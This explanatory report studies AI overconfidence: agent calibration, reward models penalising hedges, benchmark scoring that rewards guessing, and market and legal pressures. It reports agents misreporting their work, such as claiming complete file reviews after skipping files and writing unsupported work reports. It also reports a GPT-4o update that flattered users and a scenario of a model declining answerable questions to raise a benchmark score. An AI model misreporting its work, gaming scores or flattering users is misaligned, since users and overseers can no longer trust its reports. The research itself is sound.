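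Real errors are rarely independent. One misunderstanding can cause several mistakes, which concentrates the errors in fewer trips and raises the chance of a perfect trip above 54%. Agents can also notice and fix their own mistakes. But if the agent gets the arrival date wrong in step two, the later bookings can all match each other and still be useless, and a traveler who checks only whether the hotel matches the flight will find nothing wrong.

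An agent could instead give one confidence for the whole task, but current agents are bad at this. In the long search tasks studied in *Last Step Matters* (2026), agents were on average 77% confident halfway through, but their success rate was 31%. Their average confidence fell to 65% by the end, still far too high. Their confidence also did little to predict failure until they had nearly finished, so a user could seldom use it to stop a failing task early.

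Agents remain overconfident even after finishing the work. *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (2026) reports that a Gemini model, after completing its tasks, predicted a 77% success rate when the true rate was 22%. Agents were generally best calibrated when told to look for bugs in the work, but they were still overconfident.

Training may help, as it did with short answers. *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026) describes a method that rewards an agent when the confidence it states at each step matches the outcome of the whole task. In a simulated environment, the method cut calibration error from 42 points to below 12 without reducing the agent's success rate. From the first step, the trained agent's confidence could identify which tasks it would fail. It was less reliable for distinguishing good from bad attempts at the same task, which is what a user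 with one finished piece of work needs to know.

### Do agents admit what they left undone?

An agent can report that it skipped part of a job without estimating any probabilities, because it has access to the record of its actions. Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) tested whether agents do this in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*. They asked 12 models to review collections of files, for example to check a billing service for security flaws, and to explain how they had scoped the review. The researchers then compared each report with the record, leniently counting a file as read if the agent had seen a single line found only in that file.

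The researchers had also planted defects in the files. The table covers all 1,140 runs.

| What the agent did | Share of runs | Planted defects missed |
|---|---|---|
| Read something from every file | 32% | 32% |
| Skipped files and admitted it | 13% | 77% |
| Skipped files and didn't mention it | 19% | 42% |
| Skipped files and claimed a complete review | 36% | 58% |

Agents skipped at least one file in 68% of runs and admitted it in only about a fifth of those. The admissions were informative because the reviews that included them missed the most defects. Claims of completeness were nearly worthless because more than half were false (409 false and at most 366 true).

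These rates probably overstate the problem in ordinary use. The researchers designed the tasks to demand thorough reading, partly because agents didn't reliably overclaim on simpler ones. But *AgentSWE* (2026), which had agents build and improve other agents, found a similar pattern. The record contradicted nine reports, all of which had claimed success, and none of the 21 that admitted failure or partial completion. On this evidence, a user can usually believe an agent that admits a gap, but shouldn't assume the work is complete just because the agent doesn't mention one.

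In *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, Yang, He and colleagues (2026) studied reports from real conversations between software developers and agents. Of 435 reports, 37% contained at least one claim that was false or unsupported by the agent's records. Of a separate set of claims that agents retracted after users challenged them, 69% overstated what the work had achieved. In one case, an agent said its change would ensure that a database's tables existed. The developer restarted the server and got the same errors, because the agent's code discarded every instruction to create the tables.

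That developer could test the claim and push back. Sorting out such problems took an average of 4.3 more user messages and about 13 minutes of recorded agent time. A lay user might not know what to test, or might discover the failure only after relying on the work.

A second model could do some of the checking for her. Yang and colleagues built a detector that compares each claim in a report with the agent's records. It caught 87% of the unsupported claims, and 91% of the claims it flagged were unsupported. The same model caught 60% when simply asked to find unfaithful claims. A company could use such a detector to add a specific hedge to each unsupported claim, which would show the user where the problem was. She would still need a way to fix it, and the detector can't catch a mistake that doesn't show up in the records.

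None of these studies of agents' reports tested how lay users respond to them. The closest studies of delegation recruited people who already knew AI well. *Assistant or Actor?* (2026) observed 20 students who were new to delegating tasks to an agent but had all used ChatGPT. In *Following Delegation Traces to Study Human Oversight in Interaction with Multimodal AI* (2026), 56 people, most of them postgraduate students, chose whether to check an AI's answers about videos. An experiment on hedging could give lay users an agent's finished work with a report that has no hedges, one general hedge, or hedges on the doubtful parts with instructions for checking them. It could then measure how many serious errors the users caught and how much good work they rejected.

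## Do training and testing push models toward confident answers?

Training and testing both push models toward confident answers. Companies train chatbots partly on people's preferences, using a second model that predicts which answers people will like. Publicly available models of this kind mark hedged answers down far more than people's own choices seem to justify. Most tests of language models give no credit for "I don't know", so a model gets its best score by always guessing. This discourages declining to answer more than hedging, because a hedged guess usually scores the same as a confident one. By late 2026 some tests penalized wrong answers, which made declining score better than a wrong guess but still didn't reward hedging.

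### How people's preferences shape a model's tone

Preference training, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, has three steps:

1. People see two answers to the same prompt and choose the better one.
2. A reward model learns from many such choices to give each answer a score, with higher scores for answers that people would probably choose.
3. The language model writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely.

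Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, give the usual formula for the second step. For each pair of answers, training tries to make this quantity as small as possible:

−log σ(*R*(chosen) − *R*(rejected))

*R* is the reward model's score, and σ(*x*) = 1/(1 + e^−*x*) turns the gap between two scores into the chance that a person would choose the first answer. A gap of 0 means a 50% chance, a gap of 1 means 73%, and a gap of 3 means 95%.

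The formula has no term for whether an answer is true. The reward model learns which features chosen answers tend to have, including accuracy when people notice it, but also length, politeness and tone. In the third step, a language model could write its answer about spironolactone with or without "I'm not sure, but". If the version without the hedge scores higher every time, training will gradually remove the hedge, even if the people in the first step only slightly preferred answers without it.

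### A small bias in people and a large one in the reward model

Zhou and colleagues tested for a bias against hedges by having a public reward model from OpenAssistant, an open-source chatbot project, score replies to questions about capital cities. The replies used 30 common openings, like those in the trivia game. Plain statements scored 4.03 on average, replies with strengtheners 0.82, and replies with hedges −1.86.

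The researchers then searched the datasets behind that reward model, which record the text people chose from each pair. Hedges appeared in 5.02% of the rejected texts and 4.47% of the chosen ones. Strengtheners were also slightly more common in rejected texts (2.95% against 2.72%), so people weren't rewarding expressions of certainty. In pairs where one text had a hedge and the other had neither a hedge nor a strengthener, people chose the hedged text 9% less often.

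We can compare the reward model's bias against hedges with people's by converting its scores into choice rates. If the OpenAssistant scores follow the formula above, the gap of 5.89 between plain statements and hedges implies that a person would choose the plain statement 99.7% of the time. In the real comparisons, people favored plain texts only slightly, choosing the hedged text roughly 46% to 48% of the time, depending on how one reads "9% less often".

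The comparison is rough, partly because the two tests differed. People chose between whole texts that differed in many ways, while the reward model scored short replies that differed almost only in their openings. The reward model may also have learned that hedges tend to come with worse answers, and scored hedged replies lower for that reason. Similarly, people may have rejected some hedged texts because the texts were vague or wrong, so the 5.02% and 4.47% don't prove that people dislike hedging.

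*The Polite Liar* (DeVilling, 2025) gives a popular explanation for overconfident chatbots. It argues that human raters penalize answers that admit uncertainty, so training produces models that speak confidently whether or not they have grounds to. The essay is a philosophical argument without new data, and the figures from Zhou and colleagues support only part of it. The raters' penalty was small, and most of the bias toward confident answers seems to arise when a reward model turns their choices into scores. This is somewhat encouraging, because a company can fix a reward model more easily than it can change people's preferences.

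Zhou and colleagues also found that, in the GPT-3 and LLaMA-2 families, models without preference training produced more hedges than strengtheners, while models with it did the opposite. This fits the idea that preference training removes hedges, but the models date from 2023 or earlier, and the versions a company releases can differ in ways other than preference training.

### Does the reward model cause the overconfidence?

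Leng and colleagues provide better evidence about cause, although they studied confidence scores rather than verbal hedges. They took pairs of better and worse answers and added a confidence score from 0 to 10 to each. When two copies of the same answer differed only in this score, with one at 7 or more and the other at 3 or less, the reward models consistently favored the copy with the higher score, whether the answer was good or bad. When a bad answer had high confidence and a good one had low confidence, the reward models picked the bad answer much more often than they did without the scores.

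Leng and colleagues then trained two small language models, Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B. Ordinary preference training generally made the models more accurate, but it worsened both the calibration and the discrimination of their stated confidence. When the researchers used a reward model they had corrected to favor high confidence only on good answers, the trained models were better calibrated and about as accurate. A control trained on the same prompts with the uncorrected reward model did worse. So in these models, the reward model caused at least part of the overconfidence.

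### Do newer reward models still penalize hedges?

In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five public reward models, including OpenAssistant's and one that led a major reward-model leaderboard. They gave each model right and wrong answers to questions on math, common sense and general knowledge, with and without the words "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is".

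A good reward model should score a plain right answer highest, followed by a hedged right answer, a hedged wrong answer, and a plain wrong answer. All five reward models scored plain wrong answers above hedged wrong ones significantly more often than not. Hedging the right answer also made them less likely to score it above a wrong one, reducing their accuracy by 22.6% on average. A language model trained on these scores would sometimes get a higher score for a confident mistake than for a hedged correct answer.

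The correction that Fein and colleagues propose doesn't require retraining. A reward model turns each answer into a long list of numbers, **h**, and calculates the score from that list. The researchers averaged these lists for hedged answers and for plain ones, and took the difference between the two averages. Scaled to length 1, this difference is a direction, **p**, that represents hedging. They then removed that direction from every answer before the model scored it:

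**h**′ = **h** − α(**p** · **h**)**p**

The term **p** · **h** measures how strongly the answer points in the hedging direction, and α sets how much of that component to remove. With α = 1, the reward model loses all the information along that direction.

The correction reduced the bias in all five models. The remaining bias was useful, because a reward model now favored plain statements when it could pick the right answer without hedges and hedged ones when it couldn't. Average accuracy on a general test of reward models stayed at 70.1%. The effect also extended beyond the one phrase. When the original and corrected models disagreed about other kinds of answers, another language model judged the corrected model's choices to express more doubt.

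Removing all of confidence's influence on reward models can go too far. In a related test, the models chose between "low", "medium" and "high" confidence labels for an answer. The full correction raised the correlation between the chosen label and correctness from 0.18 to 0.39 for one model, but lowered it from 0.35 to 0.13 for another. Fein and colleagues found a similar problem in newer reward models trained not to favor long answers, some of which penalized long answers even when they were right. A careless attempt to stop penalizing hedges could likewise produce a chatbot that hedges everything.

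Fein and colleagues didn't train a language model with the corrected scores, so it isn't clear how many more hedges users would see or whether they would be in the right places. Still, the 22.6% figure probably doesn't just reflect the state of reward models in 2023, because four of the five were recent and among the best available.

### Why guessing pays on a test

Tests can also push models toward confident answers, even without any human dislike of hedging. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) compares language models to students taking an exam. Suppose a right answer scores 1 and both a wrong answer and "I don't know" score 0. If a model's best guess has a chance *p* of being right, guessing scores *p* on average and declining scores 0. Guessing is therefore the better strategy whenever *p* is above zero, even for a model that is only 5% sure.

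To change this, the test has to make wrong answers cost something. Kalai and colleagues choose a threshold *t* and subtract *t*/(1 − *t*) points for a wrong answer. The average score for answering is then

*p* − (1 − *p*) × *t*/(1 − *t*) = (*p* − *t*)/(1 − *t*)

which is positive only when *p* is greater than *t*. For a threshold of 75%, the penalty is 0.75/0.25, or 3 points. (The 2025 paper misprints it as 2, which would put the threshold at 67%.) A model that is 80% sure should answer, because it earns 0.8 − 0.2 × 3, or 0.2 points on average. A model that is 70% sure would lose 0.2 points on average and should say "I don't know".

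Kalai and colleagues checked ten influential benchmarks, including Humanity's Last Exam and SWE-bench, a test of fixing software. Nine marked answers only as right or wrong and gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, has a language model grade replies to real users' requests from 1 to 10. Its instructions suggest that "I don't know" would get 3 or 4, while a fair answer with factual errors would get 5 or 6.

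*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), the later version of the paper, shows how scoring can reverse a ranking. Two OpenAI models answered 4,326 short factual questions. The last three columns show their points per 100 questions under different penalties, calculated from the paper's percentages.

| Model | Right | Wrong | Declined | No penalty | Penalty of 1 | Penalty of 3 |
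|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 20.6% | 76.8% | 2.6% | 20.6 | −56.2 | −209.8 |
| GPT-5-mini | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% | 16.0 | −4.8 | −46.4 |

On accuracy alone, o4-mini scores higher than GPT-5-mini, although it gives nearly four times as many wrong answers. Any substantial penalty for wrong answers puts GPT-5-mini ahead. Part of o4-mini's advantage in accuracy came from guessing more often. When the prompt told both models always to give their best guess, GPT-5-mini got 21.8% right and o4-mini 20.2%.

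Kalai and colleagues then had four leading models answer each question twice and decline if the two answers disagreed. This safeguard cut GPT-5's accuracy from 49% to 42%, but it raised the average score from 0.05 to 0.28 when each wrong answer carried a penalty of 1. The other three models showed the same pattern. A company that looked only at accuracy would therefore reject a safeguard that it would adopt if it counted wrong answers.

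They propose stating the penalty for wrong answers in the prompt, so that a model can guess freely on an ordinary exam and hold back when mistakes are heavily penalized. The models declined more often as the stated penalty rose, but not often enough. With penalties of 3 and 9, all four models scored below zero without the safeguard, so they would have scored higher by declining every question.

### Does the argument apply to hedges?

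Training and testing only partly push models toward confident answers. If a test asks for the capital of Mauritania, a grader that looks for the final answer will give "I'm not sure, maybe it's Nouakchott" the same point as "It's Nouakchott". Right-or-wrong grading therefore better explains why a model would guess instead of saying "I don't know" than why it would leave out the hedge. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that their three categories of right, wrong and declined are deliberately simple, and that tests should also handle phrases like "I would guess".

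Another problem with stating the penalty in the prompt is that users don't do it. Someone who asks about an acne drug won't add that a wrong answer loses three points. A model could learn to follow stated penalties perfectly and still guess in ordinary conversation. Kalai and colleagues concede that tests without stated rules are closer to real use. *Why RAGs Hallucinate* (2026) runs such a test on products that look up documents before answering. It subtracts 4 points for each wrong answer, but the products aren't given this rule, so the test measures their default behavior.

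That penalty sets the threshold at 80%, but other tests set it elsewhere. A penalty of 1 puts it at 50%, and the 100-point penalty in some prompts from *Honesty over Accuracy* (2025) puts it at 99%. None of these thresholds suits everyone, because a wrong answer can do more harm to someone about to take a blood pressure drug than to someone buying an ink cartridge. A model that declines to answer has to apply one threshold for the user, but if it gives its best answer with an accurate hedge, users can decide for themselves, provided they understand the hedge and can check the answer.

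Benchmarks can reward accurate confidence directly, as ConfidenceBench does with its Brier score. Humanity's Last Exam reports calibration error, but Kalai and colleagues don't think that is a good measure of made-up answers, because a model that got every question wrong and always stated 0% confidence would have a calibration error of zero. They add that some users ignore low-confidence warnings, a fair concern given Kim and colleagues' results. But a model that put a clear "I'm not sure" on all its wrong answers would still be much safer than one that stated them plainly, and a test that counts both as equally wrong can't show the difference.

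It is also unclear how strongly benchmarks influence what companies build. Kalai and colleagues write that developers use scores to choose data, designs and training methods. Most of the team worked at OpenAI, so they were in a position to know. Yet OpenAI released GPT-5-mini even though it declined 63% of these questions and so scored lower on accuracy than an older model. A survey of scoring rules can show that guessing raises test scores, but not how much a company will give up for higher scores.

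### Which tests have changed their scoring?

The clearest change came from the company Artificial Analysis, which launched the AA-Omniscience test in November 2025. Artificial Analysis (2025) argued, much as Kalai and colleagues did, that without a penalty for wrong answers, models and the labs that train them have an incentive to attempt every question. Only three models at the time gave more right answers than wrong ones on the test. The company made an exception for tasks like writing new software features, where a failed attempt can still be useful. This exception is reasonable for a programmer who can run the code, but less so for a lay user who can't tell that it failed.

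AA-Omniscience also counts toward the company's main ranking, the Intelligence Index. According to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, accuracy on the test makes up 10% of the index and avoiding wrong answers makes up 5%. Raschka lists the weights of all nine tests in version 5.0 and shows no similar component for avoiding wrong answers in the other eight. HLE-Diamond, a refined version of Humanity's Last Exam, makes up another 10% and still gives credit only for right answers.

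The 5% weight affects guessing more than its size suggests. If a model gets half of the AA-Omniscience questions right, gets a quarter wrong and declines the rest, guessing on one more question could raise its accuracy. It could also raise its hallucination rate, the share of wrong answers among all its responses that aren't correct. If the index simply adds the weighted percentages, the guess improves the expected index score only when its chance of being right is above about 67%, compared with 50% for the test's own net score.

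The formula can lower a very accurate model's score when it answers more questions correctly. Claude Fable 5.2 gets 79% of questions right and about 12% wrong. If it correctly answered a few of the questions it now declines, its wrong answers would make up a larger share of the questions it didn't get right, and its combined score would fall slightly. A company could therefore raise the score slightly by having such a model decline questions it can answer, which doesn't help users.

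AI companies have also changed some of their reporting. Kalai and colleagues trace the net score, which subtracts wrong answers from right ones, to an Anthropic system card from 2026. OpenAI's published rules for its models rank a right answer above no answer and no answer above a wrong one, but they don't specify by how much, so they give no threshold for when to answer.

Other changes have had little to do with guessing. An earlier version of the Intelligence Index dropped MMLU-Pro, one of the nine right-or-wrong benchmarks that Kalai and colleagues listed, but VentureBeat's *Artificial Analysis overhauls its AI Intelligence Index* describes that overhaul as a response to tests becoming obsolete as models improve. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 could still top the index on its release in 2026 despite having trouble telling what it knew from what it didn't, according to *OpenAI's latest model GPT-5.5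 tops leaderboards*.

### What still explains current models?

Much of today's training uses tasks whose answers a computer can check, such as math problems and programs that have to pass tests. This training doesn't need a reward model to predict people's preferences, so a reward model's bias against hedges can't affect it. But if the training gives one point for a right answer and nothing for anything else, the argument about exams applies more directly, because the scoring rule is the training signal itself and doesn't have to influence a company's choices through a leaderboard.

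In Damani and colleagues' experiment, a model's stated confidence became uninformative when the researchers rewarded only correct answers, and improved when they also penalized misstated confidence. Rewarding only correct answers didn't punish doubt, but it gave the model no reason to express doubt accurately. Companies can therefore reward honest confidence more easily when a computer checks the answers during training, but they have to choose to score it.

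Most of what lay users ask for is harder to check automatically. A program can compare a drug's approval status with a database, but it can't easily judge a page of advice about whether to take the drug. For answers like that, companies still need a model of what people prefer, so the bias against hedges probably still matters. The evidence for this bias comes from public reward models, all with 8 billion parameters or fewer. The large AI companies keep their reward models private and may have corrected the bias or replaced human raters with written rules.

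On balance, preference training better explains why models rarely say "I'm not sure" in ordinary conversation, while grading better explains why they answer when they should say "I don't know". Neither makes overconfidence inevitable. On AA-Omniscience, Gemini 4 Argon has a far lower hallucination rate than Claude Fable 5.2. Google and Anthropic face much the same benchmarks, so a difference that large must depend partly on what each company chose to train for.

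## Does the market punish hedging?

A company that sells a hedging chatbot could lose customers, since users may prefer one that sounds sure. Experiments only partly support this. People think less of advisers who say "I'm not sure", but they often like advice that states the odds. OpenAI's account of a failed update in 2025 shows that user approval can decide whether a company releases a model. But there seems to be no public evidence of a company removing hedges to please users. Buyers who can measure a model's errors also have good reason to want hedges.

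### The commercial argument

The case for expecting too few hedges has four steps:

1. Users prefer chatbots that sound sure.
2. The chatbots that users prefer get more use and earn more money.
3. Companies therefore train or instruct their models not to hedge.
4. So accurate hedges won't reach the public unless something other than the market supplies them.

Wei Xing, a researcher at the University of Sheffield, argued in 2025 that frequent "I don't know" replies would drive users away and that estimating uncertainty requires extra computation.

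The point about computation applies to some methods more than others. Sampling many answers to every question takes a lot of computation, but Eikema and colleagues needed to do it only during training. A company could also reserve the checks that need the most computation for questions about health, law and money.

The point about users leaving concerns a chatbot that declines to answer. Users may be less likely to leave one that says "I'm not sure, but it seems like the FDA has approved it," because they still get a tentative answer. Researchers have directly studied the separate question of how much users mind the hedge.

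### Do users prefer confident answers?

In Kim and colleagues' experiment, first-person hedges made people less willing to use the system, which is the most direct evidence that hedges put users off. But people who saw these hedges still trusted the system almost as much as people who saw none, rating it 3.86 rather than 3.90 out of 5 on whether it seemed able, honest and well-meaning.

The experiment probably overstates how much hedging would hurt a company with a good model, because participants saw an uninformative hedge on about every other question. A model that hedged one answer in twenty, and was usually wrong when it did, might annoy people much less.

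Research on human advisers suggests that the wording matters too. *Do People Inherently Dislike Uncertain Advice?* (Gaertig and Simmons, 2018) reports 11 studies in which 4,806 people forecast events, mostly the results of sports games, with the help of an adviser. In most of the studies, participants rated the advice. The table shows how uncertain wordings compared with a flat prediction such as "The Cubs will win". The examples are shortened from Chicago Booth Review's *Why Uncertain Advice Might Be Better Than Overconfidence* (2020) and a blog post about the research, *Decision-makers don't dislike uncertain advice* (2022).

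| Wording | Rating compared with a flat prediction |
|---|---|
| "I am not sure, but I think the Cubs will win" | Lower |
| "The Cubs will probably win" | Lower |
| "I am 57% confident that the Cubs will win" | About the same |
| "The Cubs are more likely to win" | No lower |
| "There is a 57% chance that the Cubs will win" | Higher |

When people had to choose between two advisers, more than 80% picked the one who gave an approximate chance over the one who claimed certainty. Gaertig and Simmons conclude that advisers gain from sounding confident but not from pretending that the outcome is certain.

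This is good evidence against the idea that people simply dislike uncertainty, but it applies less well to factual questions. Nobody knows who will win tonight's game, so an adviser who says "57%" seems to understand baseball. But anyone can look up whether the FDA has approved spironolactone for acne, so a chatbot that put the chance at 57% would show that it hadn't checked. The studies also gave participants only good advice, so they don't show how people react to an adviser who is often wrong.

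Companies hoping to hedge without losing users face a bigger problem. The wording that people rated badly, "I am not sure", was also among the most effective warnings in Zhou and colleagues' trivia game. The wordings that people liked had no such effect, as participants in the 2018 studies were no less likely to follow uncertain advice than certain advice.

A follow-up, *Are People More or Less Likely to Follow Advice* (Gaertig and Simmons, 2023), found that some forms of uncertainty make advice more persuasive. In its 12 studies, 17,615 people predicted things like the total points in a football game, then saw another prediction, usually from a statistical model. Some saw only a best guess, such as 45 points. Others also saw a range, such as a 75% chance of between 30 and 60 points. In most of the studies, participants then chose which prediction to submit for a cash bonus.

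In 11 of the 12 studies, people followed the advice more often when it came with a range, although the difference wasn't always significant. This may be because a range shows people when their own guess is far off. The effect didn't depend on how good the advice was. So if a company added percentages and ranges that made its chatbot seem more honest, users might rely on it more, including when it is wrong.

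In the survey by Warren and colleagues, 79% of chatbot users said it was important to know when a chatbot was unsure about health, 77% said so about legal matters, and 72% about financial planning. Only 42% said so about role-playing and games. If people would tolerate hedging where they say it matters, a company could hedge medical and legal answers without making the rest of its product tiresome. But people may call a warning important and still dislike getting one. In Kim and colleagues' experiment, people were less keen on the system that provided a warning.

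### Mistakes that users never discover

Sounding confident is risky if users find out about mistakes. Confident errors reduced trust more than hesitant ones, both for the chatbot in Warren and colleagues' experiment and for the hypothetical eyewitnesses in research that Sah and colleagues (2013) describe. One of Warren and colleagues' interviewees, imagining a confident error, said, "I would probably not use AI again."

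However, the penalty for overconfidence depends on people discovering the errors. Gaertig and Simmons cite research in which people preferred overconfident advisers to well-calibrated ones when they couldn't easily learn who had been right. Many lay users of chatbots are in that position. For example, someone who wrongly believes that the FDA has approved her acne drug may take it for a year without learning otherwise.

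In the earlier example, a model answers 1,000 questions, gets 50 wrong, and hedges 100 answers, including 40 of the errors. Suppose the company loses a little goodwill with each hedge, and loses more when a user discovers an error that the model stated plainly than when the user discovers one it hedged. The table gives a rough estimate of how large that extra loss must be for the company to gain from hedging.

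| Share of errors that users discover | Discovered errors that had a hedge | Extra loss from a plain error, in hedges |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 40 | 2.5 |
| 25% | 10 | 10 |
| 5% | 2 | 50 |

If users discover every error, hedging is worthwhile as long as an unhedged error does at least 2.5 times as much extra damage as one hedge. If they discover one error in four, it must do at least 10 times as much, and if they discover one in twenty, 50 times. More accurate hedging would lower these thresholds, to 1, 4 and 20 if the model hedged only those 40 errors.

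The calculation ignores how a successful hedge could hurt the company. The hedge leads the user to check the answer and find a mistake she would otherwise have missed. She may be grateful for the warning, or she may just remember that the chatbot was wrong. Nobody seems to have measured which reaction is more common among regular users.

### How user approval affected a release

The best public evidence about how a company weighs user approval comes from an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT at the time. OpenAI released the update in late April 2025 and began withdrawing it on April 28 because it made the model flatter users and tell them what they wanted to hear. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains what went wrong.

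OpenAI trains its models using several reward signals, which score answers for things like accuracy, safety and whether users like them. The update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI believes that this and other changes weakened the main signal, which had been limiting flattery.

Before the release, OpenAI tested the model on a small number of users. Tests of this kind compare versions by thumbs-up ratings, side-by-side preferences, and how much people use the model. The results looked good. Some of the company's expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no test specifically for flattery. It chose to release the model rather than hold back something users liked because of a few testers' impressions, a decision it later called "the wrong call."

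The episode shows that user ratings can shape a model's training and outweigh experts' doubts about releasing it. The same process could plausibly remove hedges. A lay user who can't tell that a plain answer is wrong may give it a thumbs-up, but might not if the same answer were hedged. This is an inference, because OpenAI's account doesn't mention hedging. Flattery could also add hedges. The withdrawn model validated users' doubts too readily, and a model trained to please users may hedge to avoid contradicting them.

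OpenAI's response counts against a simple version of the commercial argument. It began withdrawing the update within days, although users in its test had liked it. In its first notice, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), the company said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and had not fully considered how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time. A company that wants to keep customers for years has reason to consider more than their immediate ratings.

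OpenAI also promised to treat problems such as hallucination and unreliability as reasons to block a release, even when user tests look good. Until then, it had used its tests for hallucination and deception more to track progress than to stop a launch. But users could see that the model was praising bad ideas, whereas they are less likely to notice, and so to complain, when an answer leaves out a needed "I'm not sure."

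The link between approval and revenue is harder to test from outside the company. People who give fewer thumbs-up don't necessarily cancel their subscriptions. A subscriber who pays a flat monthly fee brings in the same amount however many questions she asks, so the company depends on her renewing rather than on her using the chatbot more. A company that sells advertising in its chatbot gains more directly from extra use. A company could measure the effect of hedging by turning on accurate hedges for a random group of users and comparing their retention after six months with that of other users. No company seems to have published such a test.

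### The disappearance of medical disclaimers

The decline in medical disclaimers from chatbots initially looks like evidence that companies remove warnings. In *A Systematic Analysis of Declining Medical Safety Messaging in Generative AI Models*, Sharma, Alaa and Daneshjou (2025) tested models released from 2022 to 2025. They asked each model 500 medical questions that people often search for online, repeating each question three times, and counted the answers that included a disclaimer, meaning an explicit statement such as "I am not qualified to give medical advice".

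| Year of the models' release | Models tested | Answers with a disclaimer |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 1 | 26.3% |
| 2023 | 3 | 12.4% |
| 2024 | 9 | 7.5% |
| 2025 | 4 | 0.97% |

These tests show a drop, but not a steady decline across the industry. The 2022 figure comes from one model, OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo. Most of the 2024 average comes from Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash, which gave disclaimers in 57.2% of its answers, while the other eight models averaged a little over 1%. In 2025, Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash gave disclaimers in 2.1%. Google may have been following its competitors or had its own reasons.

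The disclaimers from the 2022 model, GPT-3.5 Turbo, were also oddly distributed across topics. They appeared in 80.7% of its answers about mental health but in only 0.3% of its answers about the safety of medicines and drug interactions.

The researchers also tested models on medical images and report that the rate of disclaimers fell from 19.6% in 2023 to 1.05% in 2025. Their results for individual models don't fit the second figure. Gemini 2.0 Flash still gave disclaimers for 27% of mammograms, 69% of chest X-rays and 26% of skin photographs. With those rates included, the average for the four 2025 models is about 10%, which is still a large drop from 2023.

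A disclaimer such as "I am not a doctor" is equally true whether the answer is right or wrong, while a hedge such as "I'm not sure the FDA has approved this drug for acne" expresses doubt about a single claim. If a model dropped all its disclaimers and started hedging accurately, its users would probably be better off. Sharma and colleagues didn't count hedges, though they suggest studying them in future work. They also didn't count advice to see a doctor, which may be more useful to a patient than a statement about the model's qualifications.

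In the image tests, models gave disclaimers more often for high-risk images, such as those showing pneumonia or a malignant growth, than for low-risk ones. This difference could give a patient some idea of how serious the model's reading of an image was, but not of whether that reading was correct.

The study also doesn't show why disclaimers became rarer. Sharma and colleagues say they can't tell which design changes were responsible, because companies keep those changes private. On the image tests, more accurate models gave fewer disclaimers, so companies may have thought that better models needed fewer warnings. But newer models are both more accurate and more polished, which makes the cause hard to isolate. The researchers also used the companies' programming interfaces instead of the public apps, where a company can display a warning outside the answer.

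In *AI companies have stopped warning you that their chatbots aren’t doctors*, O'Donnell quotes Pat Pataranutaporn, an MIT researcher who worked on the earlier study of public trust in AI medical answers. Pataranutaporn suggests that companies competing for users may drop disclaimers to win their trust, because people worry less about false medical advice when there is no disclaimer. This is plausible, but it comes from someone outside the companies. It also assumes that disclaimers reduce trust, but the warning icon in Liao and Sundar's experiment didn't.

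Companies can also keep a warning but make it easy to miss. The Guardian's *Google puts users at risk by downplaying health disclaimers under AI Overviews* reports that the AI summaries above Google's search results show no disclaimer when they first present medical advice. Google has said the summaries tell people when it is important to seek expert advice or verify the information.

### What companies promise

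Companies that wanted to suppress hedges would have little reason to publish rules telling their models to hedge. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) describes how the company wants its models to behave. The February 2025 version included the guideline "Express uncertainty," according to the commentary *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) also commits the company to optimizing answers for the user's benefit, not for revenue.

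However, OpenAI treats guidelines as defaults that users and developers can override, so a business that builds a chatbot on an OpenAI model could ask it to sound sure.

OpenAI has tested how well its models follow its Model Spec. *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) describes 596 prompts covering 225 points in the Spec, with another model grading the responses. GPT-4o complied on 72% of the prompts and GPT-5.4 Thinking on 87%. The paper also reports improvements in honesty and transparency.

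These scores provide little evidence about hedging. Guo and Wolfe don't give a separate result for expressing uncertainty, and each point has fewer than three prompts on average. They warn against taking the absolute scores too seriously, partly because the prompts aren't weighted by how often such situations come up. Some improvement was also likely, because OpenAI had changed the Spec since it trained the older models.

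Anthropic makes a similar commitment. *Claude's Constitution*, an outside summary of the document that guides the company's models, lists calibration among its principles of honesty. The summary also quotes Anthropic as saying that being unhelpful or overly cautious is as real a risk as being harmful or dishonest. That could discourage hedging, but the motive isn't necessarily commercial, since too much hedging also serves users badly. In the original *Claude's Constitution*, Anthropic admits that its models may not always live up to the document and says it will report where they fall short.

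A company's published promises are evidence of what it wants people to think it is aiming for, and critics can hold it to them. Its models' behavior is better evidence. Gemini 4 Argon's very low hallucination rate shows that at least one large company, Google, was willing to sell a model that often withholds an answer it would get wrong. In a study of financial advice, Gemini told people with an investment question to consult a professional instead of giving them an amount, according to the University of Georgia's *Should a chatbot manage your bank account?*

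A low hallucination rate can also help sell a model. Artificial Analysis publishes these rates, so companies can cite good ones and buyers can compare models without catching the mistakes themselves. This reduces the advantage a model gains from confident errors that go unnoticed. However, a model improves its rate by declining to answer rather than by hedging.

### Could the law require hedges?

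The European Union's AI Act comes closest of any law to requiring protection against overreliance. Kim and colleagues, writing about a draft, say that Article 14 explicitly requires companies to develop and evaluate ways of preventing overreliance. The final version is narrower. It requires companies that provide "high-risk" AI systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively and stay aware of the tendency to rely too much on the systems' output.

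High-risk systems include many of those used in hiring, in credit scoring and as safety components of medical devices. A general chatbot that someone asks about an acne drug usually isn't one. Even for high-risk systems, Article 14 mainly protects people through an overseer, such as a bank employee who reviews the system's decisions, and doesn't require the system to hedge. A company could comply through training or screen design.

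Liability gives companies another reason to be careful. *New sources of inaccuracy*, a paper on AI hallucinations, mentions Air Canada, whose website chatbot misled a customer about discounted fares for bereaved travelers. In 2024, a Canadian tribunal held the airline responsible for what the chatbot said and ordered it to pay compensation.

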